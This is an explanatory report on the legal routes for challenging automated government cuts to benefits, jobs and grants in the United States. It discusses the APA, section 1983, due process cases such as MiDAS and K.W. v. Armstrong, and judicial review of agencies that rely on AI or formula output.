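# Legal routes for challenging automated decisions in government agencies

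## What automated cuts are and how a challenge reaches court

An automated government decision is one that software makes, or that an official makes by relying on a score, flag, list or text from software. An automated cut is an automated decision that takes something away, such as a disability payment, a job or a research grant. In the United States, agencies make these cuts under laws that mostly predate the software. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman (2026) report in *United States*, a chapter of a survey in the *Italian Journal of Public Law*, that no federal statute defines an automated decision. A person who wants a court to reverse an automated cut therefore relies on older, more general law, chiefly the Constitution and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that lets people harmed by federal agency action ask a court to set it aside. The challenger must meet several threshold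 requirements before a judge considers whether the cut was lawful, and many cases end at that stage.

### What the software does

Software can decide alone, recommend an outcome to an official, or screen many cases to produce a list. In court, this distinction determines which human act, if any, a challenger can identify.

A decision is fully automated when the software's output takes effect without an official considering the individual case. For example, a program might recalculate a monthly benefit and change the payment. In the federal benefit and enforcement examples that Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman describe, an official usually still considers the case before the outcome is settled.

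The Social Security Administration's quick disability determinations show how software that recommends decisions can reduce human involvement. A model used medical history, treatment protocols and medical findings to identify claimants who were likely to qualify. At first, a human examiner and a medical expert both had to approve the claim. From 2010, the agency let examiners grant some claims without the medical expert. The system speeds up awards, but an agency could build the same kind of system to recommend refusals.

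Agencies use screening tools on whole populations. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the investment industry, runs a model over investment advisers' annual filings and labels each one high, medium or low priority for investigation. The clearest disclosed case involving cuts is in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). One of its agencies has deployed two tools from Palantir to identify grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's executive orders against diversity programs, according to FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'*. General chatbots can do similar work. In the dispute over humanities grants, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the White House unit created in January 2025 to drive cuts across agencies, sorted the grants with ChatGPT. A list of flagged grants only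 sets the order of work if officials read each grant afresh, but the screening is in effect the decision if they cancel whatever is on the list.

Automated job cuts do not require AI. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) built a web application for layoffs that applies a fixed set of rules. An agency uploads its employees' records, runs the rounds of competition that the layoff regulations prescribe, and gets back retention registers, the ranked lists that help determine who keeps a job. OPM's *Privacy Impact Assessment for Workforce Reshaping Tool (WRT)* (2025) states that the tool uses no artificial intelligence and lists as a risk that inaccurate personal data will produce inaccurate layoff results. An employee with a wrong service date on file faces much the same problem whether the software that ranked her uses AI or fixed rules.

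### What the government cuts

The kind of cut usually matters more to a challenger than the kind of software, because Congress created different legal routes for challenging cuts to payments to individuals, to staff, and to grants or whole programs.

Agencies that pay individuals decide enormous numbers of broadly similar cases. Social Security received more than 2.5 million disability claims in 2016, and claimants appealed about 700,000. Recipients are often legally entitled to the money but have few resources to fight for it.

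Large-scale staff cuts go through a procedure called a reduction in force. Under federal regulations (5 CFR part 351), the outcome depends on type of appointment, tenure, veterans' preference, length of service and performance ratings. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, describes a series of presidential orders and memoranda in the first half of 2025 that directed agencies to shrink their workforces. The rules have since changed. *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force* (Kupor, 2026) announced amendments to agency heads under which initial probationary employees and several other groups no longer compete for retention. Any software that applies the old rules needs to be updated.

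Grants are fewer and larger, and typically go to a university, a charity or a state government. Much of the harm from a cut falls on patients or students who never dealt with the agency. Grant terms also resemble a contract, which causes considerable trouble for challenges because the Tucker Act sends contract claims against the United States to a specialised court.

### How much AI the government reports

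The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, collects a yearly inventory of AI uses from federal agencies. The latest consolidated inventory, for 2025, listed 3,611 uses as of 14 April 2026, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). They labelled 445 "high-impact", OMB's term for uses whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of those.

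Reported growth rates for federal AI use differ because they start from different 2024 totals. Government Executive gives 105%, starting from 1,757 uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, starting from a fuller total, which Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman put at 2,133. Some of the growth also comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman attributed the jump to changed reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

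The inventory is a poor measure of automated cuts. Many entries concern back-office work. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and lets other agencies report twenty common office uses collectively, including summarising long reports and writing first drafts. If an official has a chatbot summarise a grant file before cancelling the grant, the agency could report that use collectively unless it judges the use high-impact. Brookings notes that the inventories also leave out AI deployed through DOGE. They presumably exclude fixed-rule software, such as OPM's layoff tool, as well.

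Agencies presumed 110 further uses to be high-impact and then determined that they were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, called that definition "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. Screening tools seem especially likely to escape the label, since an official can nearly always say that the tool's list was only a starting point. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general told the agency to classify its high-impact uses better. The label matters to people harmed by a decision because only deployed high-impact uses require an agency to state whether a person can appeal the AI's output. Brookings found that more than 85% of the entries for those uses lacked some of the required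 risk information.

### The questions a challenger must answer

Suppose a charity runs a clinic on a federal grant. A screening tool flags the grant, an official cancels it, and the charity believes the cancellation broke the law. *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes the hurdles the charity faces. A lawyer might take them in this order.

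Sovereign immunity bars any claim against the United States unless Congress has allowed it in the text of a statute. Three statutes provide most of that permission. The APA, as amended in 1976, lets people sue federal agencies, and officials in their official capacity, for relief other than money damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act permits damages for certain wrongs by federal employees, such as negligence. The Tucker Act covers contract claims and some other demands for money. A charity that wants its grant reinstated will sue under the APA, and the government may well respond that the claim is really for money under a contract.

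Besides consent, the charity needs a law that entitles it to go to court, called a cause of action. If no more specific statute provides one, the APA offers a general right to challenge final agency action for which "there is no other adequate remedy in a court". The options outside the APA are limited. A plaintiff can bring a claim that the official acted with no legal authority at all (an ultra vires claim), or ask for mandamus, an order compelling an official to perform a clear duty. Courts reserve mandamus for extraordinary circumstances. White House memoranda on AI bind agencies but, as Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman point out, give citizens no means of enforcing them.

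The plaintiff must also have standing to sue, which requires a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that is fairly traceable to the defendant and that a court ruling would probably redress. The charity easily qualifies because it has lost its grant. Its patients might also qualify, but a taxpayer who merely objects to the software does not.

The act must also be one that courts can review. Under the APA, that means a final agency action, where the agency has finished deciding and legal consequences follow. The cancellation letter qualifies. The screening tool's flag alone probably does not. The agency's overall use of AI does not qualify either, because the Supreme Court requires a challenger to attack a particular action that causes harm. Courts cannot review even a final action if another statute bars review, or if Congress left the matter so completely to the agency that a court has "no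 law to apply". However, courts start from a strong presumption that Congress wanted review.

The ordinary federal trial courts, called district courts, can hear APA claims under their general jurisdiction over federal law (28 U.S.C. 1331), but Congress has sent many types of claim to other courts, or to an agency or board first. Some plaintiffs must exhaust the agency's own appeals before they sue. The default deadline for civil suits against the United States is six years from the injury, though many statutes set much shorter ones. Evidence may not last that long, because a records schedule cited in OPM's privacy assessment lets agencies destroy layoff records two years after the program closes.

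As a remedy, a court applying the APA can set the cancellation aside or order the agency to do something it has unlawfully failed to do, but it cannot award damages. If the clinic closed while the case was pending, a ruling that the agency acted unlawfully may not help it much.

Much of the law on these challenges is in the six sections of the APA's chapter on judicial review (5 U.S.C. 701 to 706). Section 701 excludes cases where a statute bars review or the matter is left to agency discretion. Section 702 gives the right of review and contains the government's 1976 consent to be sued, section 703 covers the form of the case and where to bring it, and section 704 requires final agency action. Section 705 allows a court to postpone an agency's action while it considers the case. Section 706 lists the grounds for setting an action aside, which include exceeding the agency's statutory powers,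 violating the Constitution, skipping a required procedure, and acting in a way that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". To decide whether an action was arbitrary or capricious, a court asks whether the agency considered the relevant facts and gave a rational explanation, and it looks only at the reasons the agency itself relied on. Since 2024, courts have owed agencies no deference on the meaning of a statute. It should follow that when an agency builds its reading of a benefit law into software, a judge decides afresh whether that reading is right.

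### When the defendant is a state

The APA applies only to federal authorities, so it does not cover many benefit cuts, because state, tribal and local governments administer public benefits that HHS funds. People usually challenge those cuts under 42 U.S.C. 1983, an 1871 statute that lets them sue anyone who, acting under state law, deprives them of a right protected by the Constitution or federal law.

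A plaintiff can win under the APA by showing that an agency reasoned badly, without proving a constitutional violation, but cannot get damages. Section 1983 requires proof that a federal right was violated, and it allows damages against cities, counties and individual officials, although officials have a defence called qualified immunity unless the law was already clear. The Supreme Court held in *Will v. Michigan Department of State Police* (1989) that a state is not a "person" whom section 1983 allows people to sue. Plaintiffs can instead sue the responsible state official for an order to obey federal law in future, which *Ex parte Young* (1908) permits. But in *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), a case about welfare payments, the Court refused to let federal judges order a state to pay benefits it had wrongly withheld in the past. If a state program cuts a family's benefits in January and the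 family wins in federal court in December, the court may restore the payments but cannot order the state to pay for the months between.

No statute like section 1983 exists for federal officials. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court recognised a damages claim against individual federal officers for some constitutional violations, but the claim does not extend to agencies, and the Court has since narrowed it sharply. In their research agenda *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) ask whether Congress should create a federal damages claim for people whose rights the government violates using AI.

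### The argument that there is a gap

The worry about automated cuts can take the form of an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. AI makes mass cuts cheap, and hard for the people affected to see.
2. Each threshold rule removes some claims from court, whether or not the cut was lawful.
3. Different rules remove different claims, so the removals add up.
4. Therefore some unlawful cuts never get effective review, meaning a decision by a body that can stop the cut, reverse it or make good the loss in time to matter.

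Some evidence supports the first premise. In 2025 The Independent, citing sources who spoke to Reuters, reported that a revamped version of AutoRIF, an old Pentagon layoff program, produced layoff targets much faster than the labour-intensive manual process. Outsiders could not tell how its developers had changed it, as Kunkler (2025) complained in *Seems a bit DOGE-y*. Records may also be patchy. The National Archives advised agencies in August 2026 that using AI does not automatically create a federal record, according to Graham (2026) in *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest, as a hypothesis for research, that if an agency can act across thousands of cases before a judge can issue an order, people must rely on remedies after the fact, which are harder to get against the federal government.

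The second premise is nearly true by definition, since threshold rules remove claims without deciding their merits. The third needs more care, because a claim that a district court declines to hear may belong before a board, in an agency appeal or in another court. The removals add up to a gap only where that alternative is missing, too slow or unable to order anything useful, and this has to be shown for each kind of cut.

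Defenders of the threshold rules would say the rules are meant to keep some cases out of court. Courts exist to vindicate individual rights, and the Congressional Research Service summarises the Supreme Court's position that judges must not use this power to supervise agencies generally, which is Congress's role. The point is strongest for spending and staffing. When Congress gives an agency a lump sum, the Supreme Court lets the agency decide how to divide it, because the purpose of the lump sum was flexibility. Voters can also want a smaller government. *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, takes it as given that they endorsed the president's complaint about a slow and unaccountable bureaucracy, though it expresses concern about the automation that followed. On this view, the remedy for a bad cut is political, and Congress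 can let courts hear more challenges to cuts if it wants to, as it did in 1976.

The rival view is most persuasive when a cut is unwise but lawful, whereas the gap argument concerns unlawful cuts. A cut is often unlawful because Congress ordered the money spent or set the terms on which staff may lose their jobs. In those cases, leaving the matter to the elected branches means choosing between Congress and the executive. Defenders of the rival view can reply that Congress has its own means of resisting, including appropriations and oversight hearings. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that these will keep pace, because they expect AI to strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts.

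## Notice and a fair hearing when an algorithm cuts benefits

People who live on public benefits can challenge a cut under procedural due process, the right to notice and a fair chance to be heard before the government takes away a protected interest. The Fifth Amendment requires this of federal agencies, and the Fourteenth requires it of states. A charity with a cancelled grant usually lacks this argument. The best-known rulings on algorithmic benefit cuts concern states, which run unemployment insurance, food benefits and Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes. Claimants have won many of those cases, with results ranging from a clearer letter to a share of $20 million.

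### What the Constitution requires before a cut

In the late 1960s New York City could stop a family's welfare payments seven days after sending a letter. The family could object in writing, but got a hearing only after the money had stopped. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the hearing had to come first, because a mistaken cut could leave an eligible person with nothing to live on during the appeal. The Court required timely notice with reasons, a chance to present evidence in person and question adverse witnesses, and permission to bring a lawyer, but not a full trial. The decision-maker had to be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and explain the result.

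Six years later the Court declined to extend this to every benefit. The Social Security Administration had ended George Eldridge's disability payments after reading his answers to a questionnaire and reports from two doctors. It told him why and let him reply in writing, with a full hearing available afterwards. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) held that this was enough. To decide how much procedure the Constitution requires, a court weighs three factors:

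1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and how much additional or different safeguards would probably help;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost largely because disability payments, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, and because the Court thought doctors could convey medical facts well enough on paper. He could also collect the missed payments if he won later. *Goldberg* still governs cases about ending welfare benefits. For federal benefits, a claimant must usually exhaust the agency's appeals before a court will hear these claims.

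Suppose a state replaces a nurse's assessment with a formula, and the formula cuts a disabled man's home care from 40 hours a week to 25. His interest resembles the one in *Goldberg*, since he needs help with eating and washing during his appeal, and money cannot make up for a month of missed care. On the second factor, anyone with the data can measure the software's error rate, while courts rarely have such a measure for human officials. The *Mathews* Court looked at the risk of error across the general run of cases, so a high error rate in the whole program helps each claimant. The state's best argument, under the third factor, is that it adopted the formula partly to save staff time, and thousands of hearings would use up the savings. But some safeguards cost very little, such as having a program that adds up points to set a budget also print the points that changed since last year.

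Automation does not by itself violate due process. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that it would have decided the case the same way if staff had run the whole process. But the judges added that it made no sense, as policy, to let a computer program make findings of fraud, which depend on a person's intent.

### Common defects in automated cuts

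Lawsuits over automated cuts tend to run several complaints together. They are easier to assess separately, because each one calls for a different repair.

The most basic defect is the lack of usable notice. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which made fully automated decisions about fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system searched for discrepancies in claimants' records, sent out questionnaires, reached a finding by following a logic tree, and began collection. It found fraud if a person failed to return the questionnaire, or if they had earned money in a quarter but reported no income for one of its weeks. Australia's Robodebt scheme drew similar inferences from averaged income.

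Many of those questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using. According to Justia's summary of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), most claimants learned of the finding only after the appeal deadline, and the agency did not answer their calls. It garnished wages and intercepted tax refunds. The state's auditor general reviewed 22,000 of the findings, and 93% did not involve fraud. The error rate may have been different in the cases that were not reviewed, but it was probably still too high to defend. MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people before the agency switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015.

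People can also lose the chance to be heard because an agency has too few staff. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a case about Missouri's food benefits, applicants had to complete an interview, could not get through to the state's call centre, and were then denied benefits for missing the interview. In 2024 a federal judge found that the state had violated the federal food-benefits statute and disability law. Accurate eligibility rules would not have prevented these denials, so an agency that automates its decisions and cuts the staff who answer the phones runs the same risk even if its software works.

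A notice can also arrive without giving reasons. Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for an institution, and it sets each person an annual budget. An assessor visits, fills in a form of about six pages, and enters the answers into the state's budget software. The software starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts for each need. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, describes a woman whose calculation began at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. A care manager later reviewed her service plan, but the plan had to fit the budget.

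Idaho changed the formula in July 2011 and many budgets fell, by as much as 42% according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint*. The notices gave the new figure without explaining the drop, and the state called its method a trade secret. A judge restored the old budgets in a preliminary injunction. According to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the state argued on appeal that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and upheld the injunction, holding that a notice must contain enough detail for the recipient to prepare a response.

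The trial judge applied that test closely. Idaho's third draft notice had a box for the assessor to tick if she had "observed or verified" a change in the person's abilities. The judge rejected the draft because an assessor who relied on someone else's account could tick the box, and the recipient would not know where the information came from. He also ordered the state to let people use the assessor's scoring booklet in their appeals. The state had kept the booklet out of hearings because a publisher owned the copyright, although a difference of a few points in the scoring could change a person's budget by thousands of dollars. The judge weighed the *Mathews* factors and found that the risk of mistakes outweighed the publisher's possible losses, which a protective order could limit.

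Idaho's appeals also lacked any ascertainable standard. A program manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature nor the department had defined the phrase, so managers used their own judgment, and they did not explain refusals. The judge held that due process required a written definition, and noted that clear standards would also make hearings quicker. This problem is rare with a fixed formula, which applies the same rule to everyone, but it could easily arise when an official asks a chatbot to pick out files using a loosely worded instruction.

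The formula itself may be unreliable. Idaho built its budget tool from 3,512 old records, but so many contained errors or gaps that the statistical software could use only 733. One discarded record gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The remaining data underrepresented one region, and the state never did the yearly recalculation it knew the tool needed. Its own staff estimated that the tool set inadequate budgets for 10% to 15% of participants. When people could still ask for a human to reconsider the figure, 62% of the reconsidered budgets went up. The people who asked presumably had the most to complain about, so 62% is not the tool's overall error rate, but the state had no better figure because it had never measured that rate.

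The judge held that the tool was unreliable enough to deprive people of property arbitrarily, and that this alone violated due process. The holding goes further than any other in these cases, but the parties later settled, so it rests on one trial judge's opinion.

### Whether hearings can correct a faulty formula

One objection is that *Goldberg* prescribes the wrong remedy. The hearing it requires is designed for cases where a caseworker has misjudged one family and the facts can show it. When a formula miscalculates benefits for hundreds of people, a hearing corrects the error only for those who appeal. Sometimes it doesn't help even them. In Idaho, hearing officers could send a case back to the care manager but could not change a budget.

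The evidence from Idaho supports the objection. A state coordinator told the court that almost none of her clients could fill in a hearing request without help, and that the hearing alone usually took two to four hours. As of March 2015, 859 participants had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them. The state replied that each person had a planning team, but it did not pay anyone on the team specifically for working on an appeal. The judge ordered the state to secure a commitment from a competent helper before it confirmed any cut. That would certainly make the hearings fairer, but it would also make them more expensive, and individual hearings are an inefficient way to deal with an arithmetic error that affects hundreds of people.

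Hearings can expose a systemic fault that nobody was looking for. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that once people began contesting findings by MiDAS, the agency's automated system, their lawyers discovered that the agency could not produce evidence of fraud. The agency would have learned this for much less money if it had counted how many of its findings were reversed. Hearings reveal such faults only if enough people appeal and somebody notices the pattern.

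A more direct route is to challenge the formula on behalf of everyone it affects. The Idaho judge certified a class covering the program's 3,600 or so participants, along with applicants, and gave the state 90 days to produce plans for improving the tool and testing it regularly. He did not specify the repair, because the two sides' experts disagreed about it and he thought an agreed solution would be better than one he imposed. The parties settled in 2016. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page, last updated in November 2025, the state has yet to put a fair system in place, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps a judge carry out an order, to speed things up. The injunction has protected people from some cuts in the meantime, but it is much harder for a court to get a good formula built than to stop a bad one.

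Due process also gives people little help in challenging a formula that is accurate but ungenerous. Congress reduced a food-stamp deduction in 1981, and the Supreme Court held in *Atkins v. Parker* (1985) that recipients had no right to individual hearings about the change because the legislative process had given them all the process they were due. The same would be true if a state legislature lawfully enacted a less generous care formula. The Idaho judge accepted that all state benefits have budget limits. The budget tool was vulnerable because the state was supposed to be measuring people's needs, and its own staff estimated that the tool often measured them wrongly.

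### How Arkansas claimants won on rulemaking

The Arkansas home-care cases are probably the most famous successful challenge to a benefits algorithm in the United States, but the ruling that stopped the algorithm did not depend on due process.

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to decide how many hours of help a disabled person needed each week. The state then adopted Resource Utilization Groups, a system in which an algorithm sorted people into tiers by their diagnoses and answers to questions. Each tier had a fixed number of hours that nurses could no longer adjust. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that most recipients could get fewer than 40 hours a week under the new system, down from maximums of 48 and 56 in the two earlier programs. Almost half of the program's recipients lost hours. Seven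 of them sued in state court and alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. They described going without food, lying in soiled clothing and missing medical treatment.

A separate federal lawsuit, *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, challenged the notices and led to a 2016 order requiring them to explain each cut in plain terms. The state case, *Ledgerwood*, relied on Arkansas's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires an agency to tell the public what a proposed rule will do. The state's notice had announced the merger of the two care programs without describing the switch to the algorithm. In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that this did not substantially comply with the act and barred the state from using the system for anyone until it adopted the rule properly. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*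 gives the same account of the ruling.

This ground had large advantages for the claimants. They did not have to prove that the algorithm was inaccurate, which would have required data and an expert. They also did not have to go through the agency's appeals first, because the Arkansas Supreme Court had excused them from that in 2017, when it upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs. Because the defect was in how the agency had adopted the rule, the 2018 order covered the whole program.

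The weakness of a procedural challenge is that an agency can cure the failure by following the procedure. Within a week, Arkansas had an emergency rule restoring the algorithm. Griffen suspended it and held the agency in contempt, but the state supreme court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in April 2019. By then the agency had invited comments, held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule. Griffen lifted his ban on 8 October 2018, less than five months after imposing it. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the agency's appeal as moot, and no court in the case decided whether the algorithm was any good.

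The ban also hurt some of the people it was meant to help. The claimants' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, argued that nurses could go back to using their judgment, but federal Medicaid officials refused to allow it, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The state said it therefore had no lawful way to assess anyone, and by October almost 2,400 applications were waiting. A court that blocks a formula should probably ask what the agency will use instead.

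Arkansas replaced the algorithm in January 2019. In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the claimants' legal team gives some credit to lawmakers and to the videos, workshops and news coverage that pressured them. That seems right, since the court order had expired by then. The lawsuit had gained time and forced the state to explain itself publicly.

This route may be narrower for claimants facing a federal agency. The federal APA exempts rules about grants, benefits and contracts from its requirement to consult the public. Some statutes require consultation anyway. HHS had voluntarily followed the APA requirement for such rules since 1971, but it withdrew that commitment in 2025.

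### Money for the months without benefits

Improving future notices does not compensate people for benefits they have already lost. Federal courts generally cannot order a state to repay benefits it wrongly withheld, so these people need to sue another defendant or use another court.

Claimants can sue the responsible officials personally. The new Arkansas system still used an algorithm, and the claimants' lawyers say it found 30% of people in the program ineligible for any care. Three people who had each received 30 to 33 hours of care a week lost some or all of it. They asked the state to continue their care until their hearings, as Medicaid rules required, but the state cut it off for about two months in one case and three in the others. The state called this a mistake. The plaintiffs alleged that its computers were programmed to make cuts by the tenth day after a notice, whether or not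 the person had appealed. If they are right, the unlawful cuts resulted from a scheduling rule in the software, and the accuracy of the assessment hardly mattered.

The officials claimed qualified immunity, arguing that the law had not been clear. The Eighth Circuit rejected that defence in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), at a stage when courts assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. It held that people had a clearly established right to adequate notice of a cut, and cited *Jacobs*, which had concerned the same program. *Jacobs* made the later case easier because Arkansas officials could no longer plausibly say that the law was unclear. The state settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to repair its notices and appeals, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*.

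Michigan claimants sued in both state and federal court. Grant Bauserman, a plaintiff in the state case, had collected unemployment benefits until March 2014. That December, the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He appealed on time through the agency's website, but the agency took his tax refund the following June, before the matter was resolved. In September 2015 it declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money. He and others sued the agency for damages under the due process clause of Michigan's constitution.

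In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled for the plaintiffs by four votes to three. It held that people can recover damages from the state for violations of the Michigan constitution unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right, or another branch has already provided a remedy at least as protective as a lawsuit. The unemployment statute's appeals did not meet that standard, because the plaintiffs were challenging the process that had taken their property rather than the amount of their benefits. The main dissent argued that only the legislature can create a claim for damages. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) observes that federal law is now close to the dissent's position. Weeks before the Michigan ruling, the US Supreme Court had all but ended new damages claims based directly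 on the federal constitution.

A judge approved a $20 million settlement in *Bauserman* in January 2024, nearly nine years after the litigation began, and about 3,000 people shared it. The class was far smaller than the 40,000 accused because, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), it covered only people who had paid money or lost tax refunds without a chance to be heard. The state had separately reimbursed others. Some people lost their claims only because they missed a deadline, including one of the three original plaintiffs, who had not filed within six months of the first seizure.

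In the federal case, *Cahoo*, the Sixth Circuit let the due process claim proceed in 2019 because the complaint described a computer ending people's benefits without a prior hearing, which *Goldberg* plainly forbids. But the trial judge later refused to let the plaintiffs represent a class, and evidence showed that the four who remained had not lost ongoing payments. The agency, through MiDAS, had accused them of fraud after their benefits ended, issued notices with 30 days to appeal, and collected the money months or years later. In 2023 the appeals court granted immunity to the last two officials because no earlier case had clearly held a process like that unconstitutional.

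Judge Alice Batchelder dissented. She thought the injury happened when the software issued its finding and penalties, so a notice sent with the finding came too late. The majority thought it happened later, when money was seized. The disagreement matters for any automated system that flags people first and takes their money afterwards. On the majority's view, an agency can let software reach a conclusion without human involvement if it sends adequate notice and allows an appeal before collecting. That is a reasonable reading of *Goldberg* if the notices arrive. Some notices sent to two plaintiffs came back as undeliverable, but nobody had shown that the two officials were responsible for delivery.

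Michigan made a related mistake during the pandemic. It ordered people to repay benefits before determining whether they had filed valid protests or appeals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024). The lawsuit over these orders ended in a $55 million settlement, which received final approval in May 2025.

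A more recent ruling makes federal court less useful to people whose benefits a state has ended. In *Filyaw v. Corsi*, decided by the Eighth Circuit in August 2025, a Nebraska woman argued that the notice ending her Medicaid coverage violated due process. The court held that the state's immunity barred the relief she wanted because she had not alleged an ongoing violation, according to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*. Her lawyers count six federal appeals courts that would have allowed such a suit and two that would not.

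This result is in tension with *Elder*, from the same court. The Arkansas plaintiffs could seek an order about future conduct because the state had restored their care and would reassess them each year, so the harm could recur. Someone the state has removed from the program has no future assessment to cite. If both rulings stand, a person who has lost all benefits from a program may have a weaker claim in federal court than one who is still enrolled, at least in the seven states of the Eighth Circuit.

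### Who has something that due process protects

The right to notice and a hearing depends on having a protected interest. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university declined to rehire a teacher whose one-year contract had ended. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing because a person needs "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to a benefit, and wanting or expecting it is not enough. The entitlement must come from a source such as a statute or a contract. A Medicaid recipient has such a claim because the law requires the state to cover everyone who meets the conditions.

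Applicants have a less certain right to notice and a hearing than people already receiving benefits. The Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants can have a property interest in a benefit they have yet to receive. Several appeals courts say they can if the law requires the agency to pay everyone who qualifies. The Federal Circuit took that view of veterans' disability benefits in *Cushman v. Shinseki* (2009). Medicaid and food-benefit applicants may not need the constitutional argument, because federal statutes give them hearings. The uncertainty would matter more in a program with no such statute, where an agency could use software to reject applicants with less legal risk than if it cut existing recipients' benefits.

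People who apply to a discretionary program usually have no entitlement to its benefits. The Supreme Court said in *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) that a benefit is not protected if officials may grant or deny it as they choose. Suppose a city has a fund for emergency housing and its staff may help whichever families they think most deserving. If software ranks a family too low to get help, the family has no due process claim, however bad the ranking is. The family might have a claim if the city adopted a binding rule that every family above a certain score gets help. By giving up its discretion, the city would arguably have created an entitlement to a correct score. Many agencies' lawyers will avoid this by describing the score as advisory.

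Most grant holders would struggle to establish a constitutional right to a hearing. A university with a research grant has an agreement, sometimes for several years, but courts are reluctant to treat ordinary government contracts as property protected by due process. In *S & D Maintenance Co. v. Goldin* (1988), the Second Circuit refused to do so for a company that maintained New York City's parking meters. It contrasted the company's contract with arrangements marked by permanence, such as tenure, or extreme dependence, such as welfare. A grant that the agency may end when its priorities change is much less permanent than tenure. The people whom the grant serves have an even weaker claim. When the government withdrew funding from a nursing home, the Supreme Court held in *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980) that the residents had no right to a hearing, because the decision harmed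 them only indirectly.

If a charity's clinic loses its grant after a screening tool flags it, the charity would be unwise to rely mainly on due process. It would do better to argue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) that the agency had no rational basis for cancelling the grant, because that claim does not require an entitlement. To make it, the charity will need to find out what the tool produced and how much the official relied on it.

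## How courts find out and judge what the AI did

When an agency cancels a grant that a screening tool flagged, the cancellation letter may well not mention the tool. The grant holder has to find out what the software did and then persuade a judge that the agency acted unlawfully by relying on it. The fullest public account of such a dispute is a 2026 ruling on humanities grants that DOGE staff sorted with ChatGPT. The grant holders won, but the most damaging evidence emerged only after the judge ordered the government to produce it. She did not decide whether relying on ChatGPT's answers was arbitrary under the APA.

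### Reasons, records and pretext

The APA's ban on arbitrary action includes a duty to give reasons. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a federal agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency had doubts about the belts but never considered requiring airbags alone, and the Supreme Court ruled against it. An agency must examine the relevant data and connect it rationally to its choice. It must not rely on factors Congress did not want considered, ignore an important aspect of the problem, contradict the evidence, or reach a result too implausible to attribute to expertise.

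This test is hard to apply to software output. A risk score of 0.73 doesn't explain a decision unless someone can say what raises or lowers the score. A chatbot produces sentences that look like reasons, but they may not describe how the model reached its answer.

Courts have long experience with computer models, mostly from environmental cases. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2001), a federal appeals court allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to use a model to forecast power plants' fuel use, but sent the forecasts back because plants in some states had already passed the level projected for years later and the agency had not explained why. Under this approach, an agency can use an imperfect model if it can explain the model's assumptions and respond to evidence that the model is wrong. An official who asks a general chatbot a question will struggle to do this.

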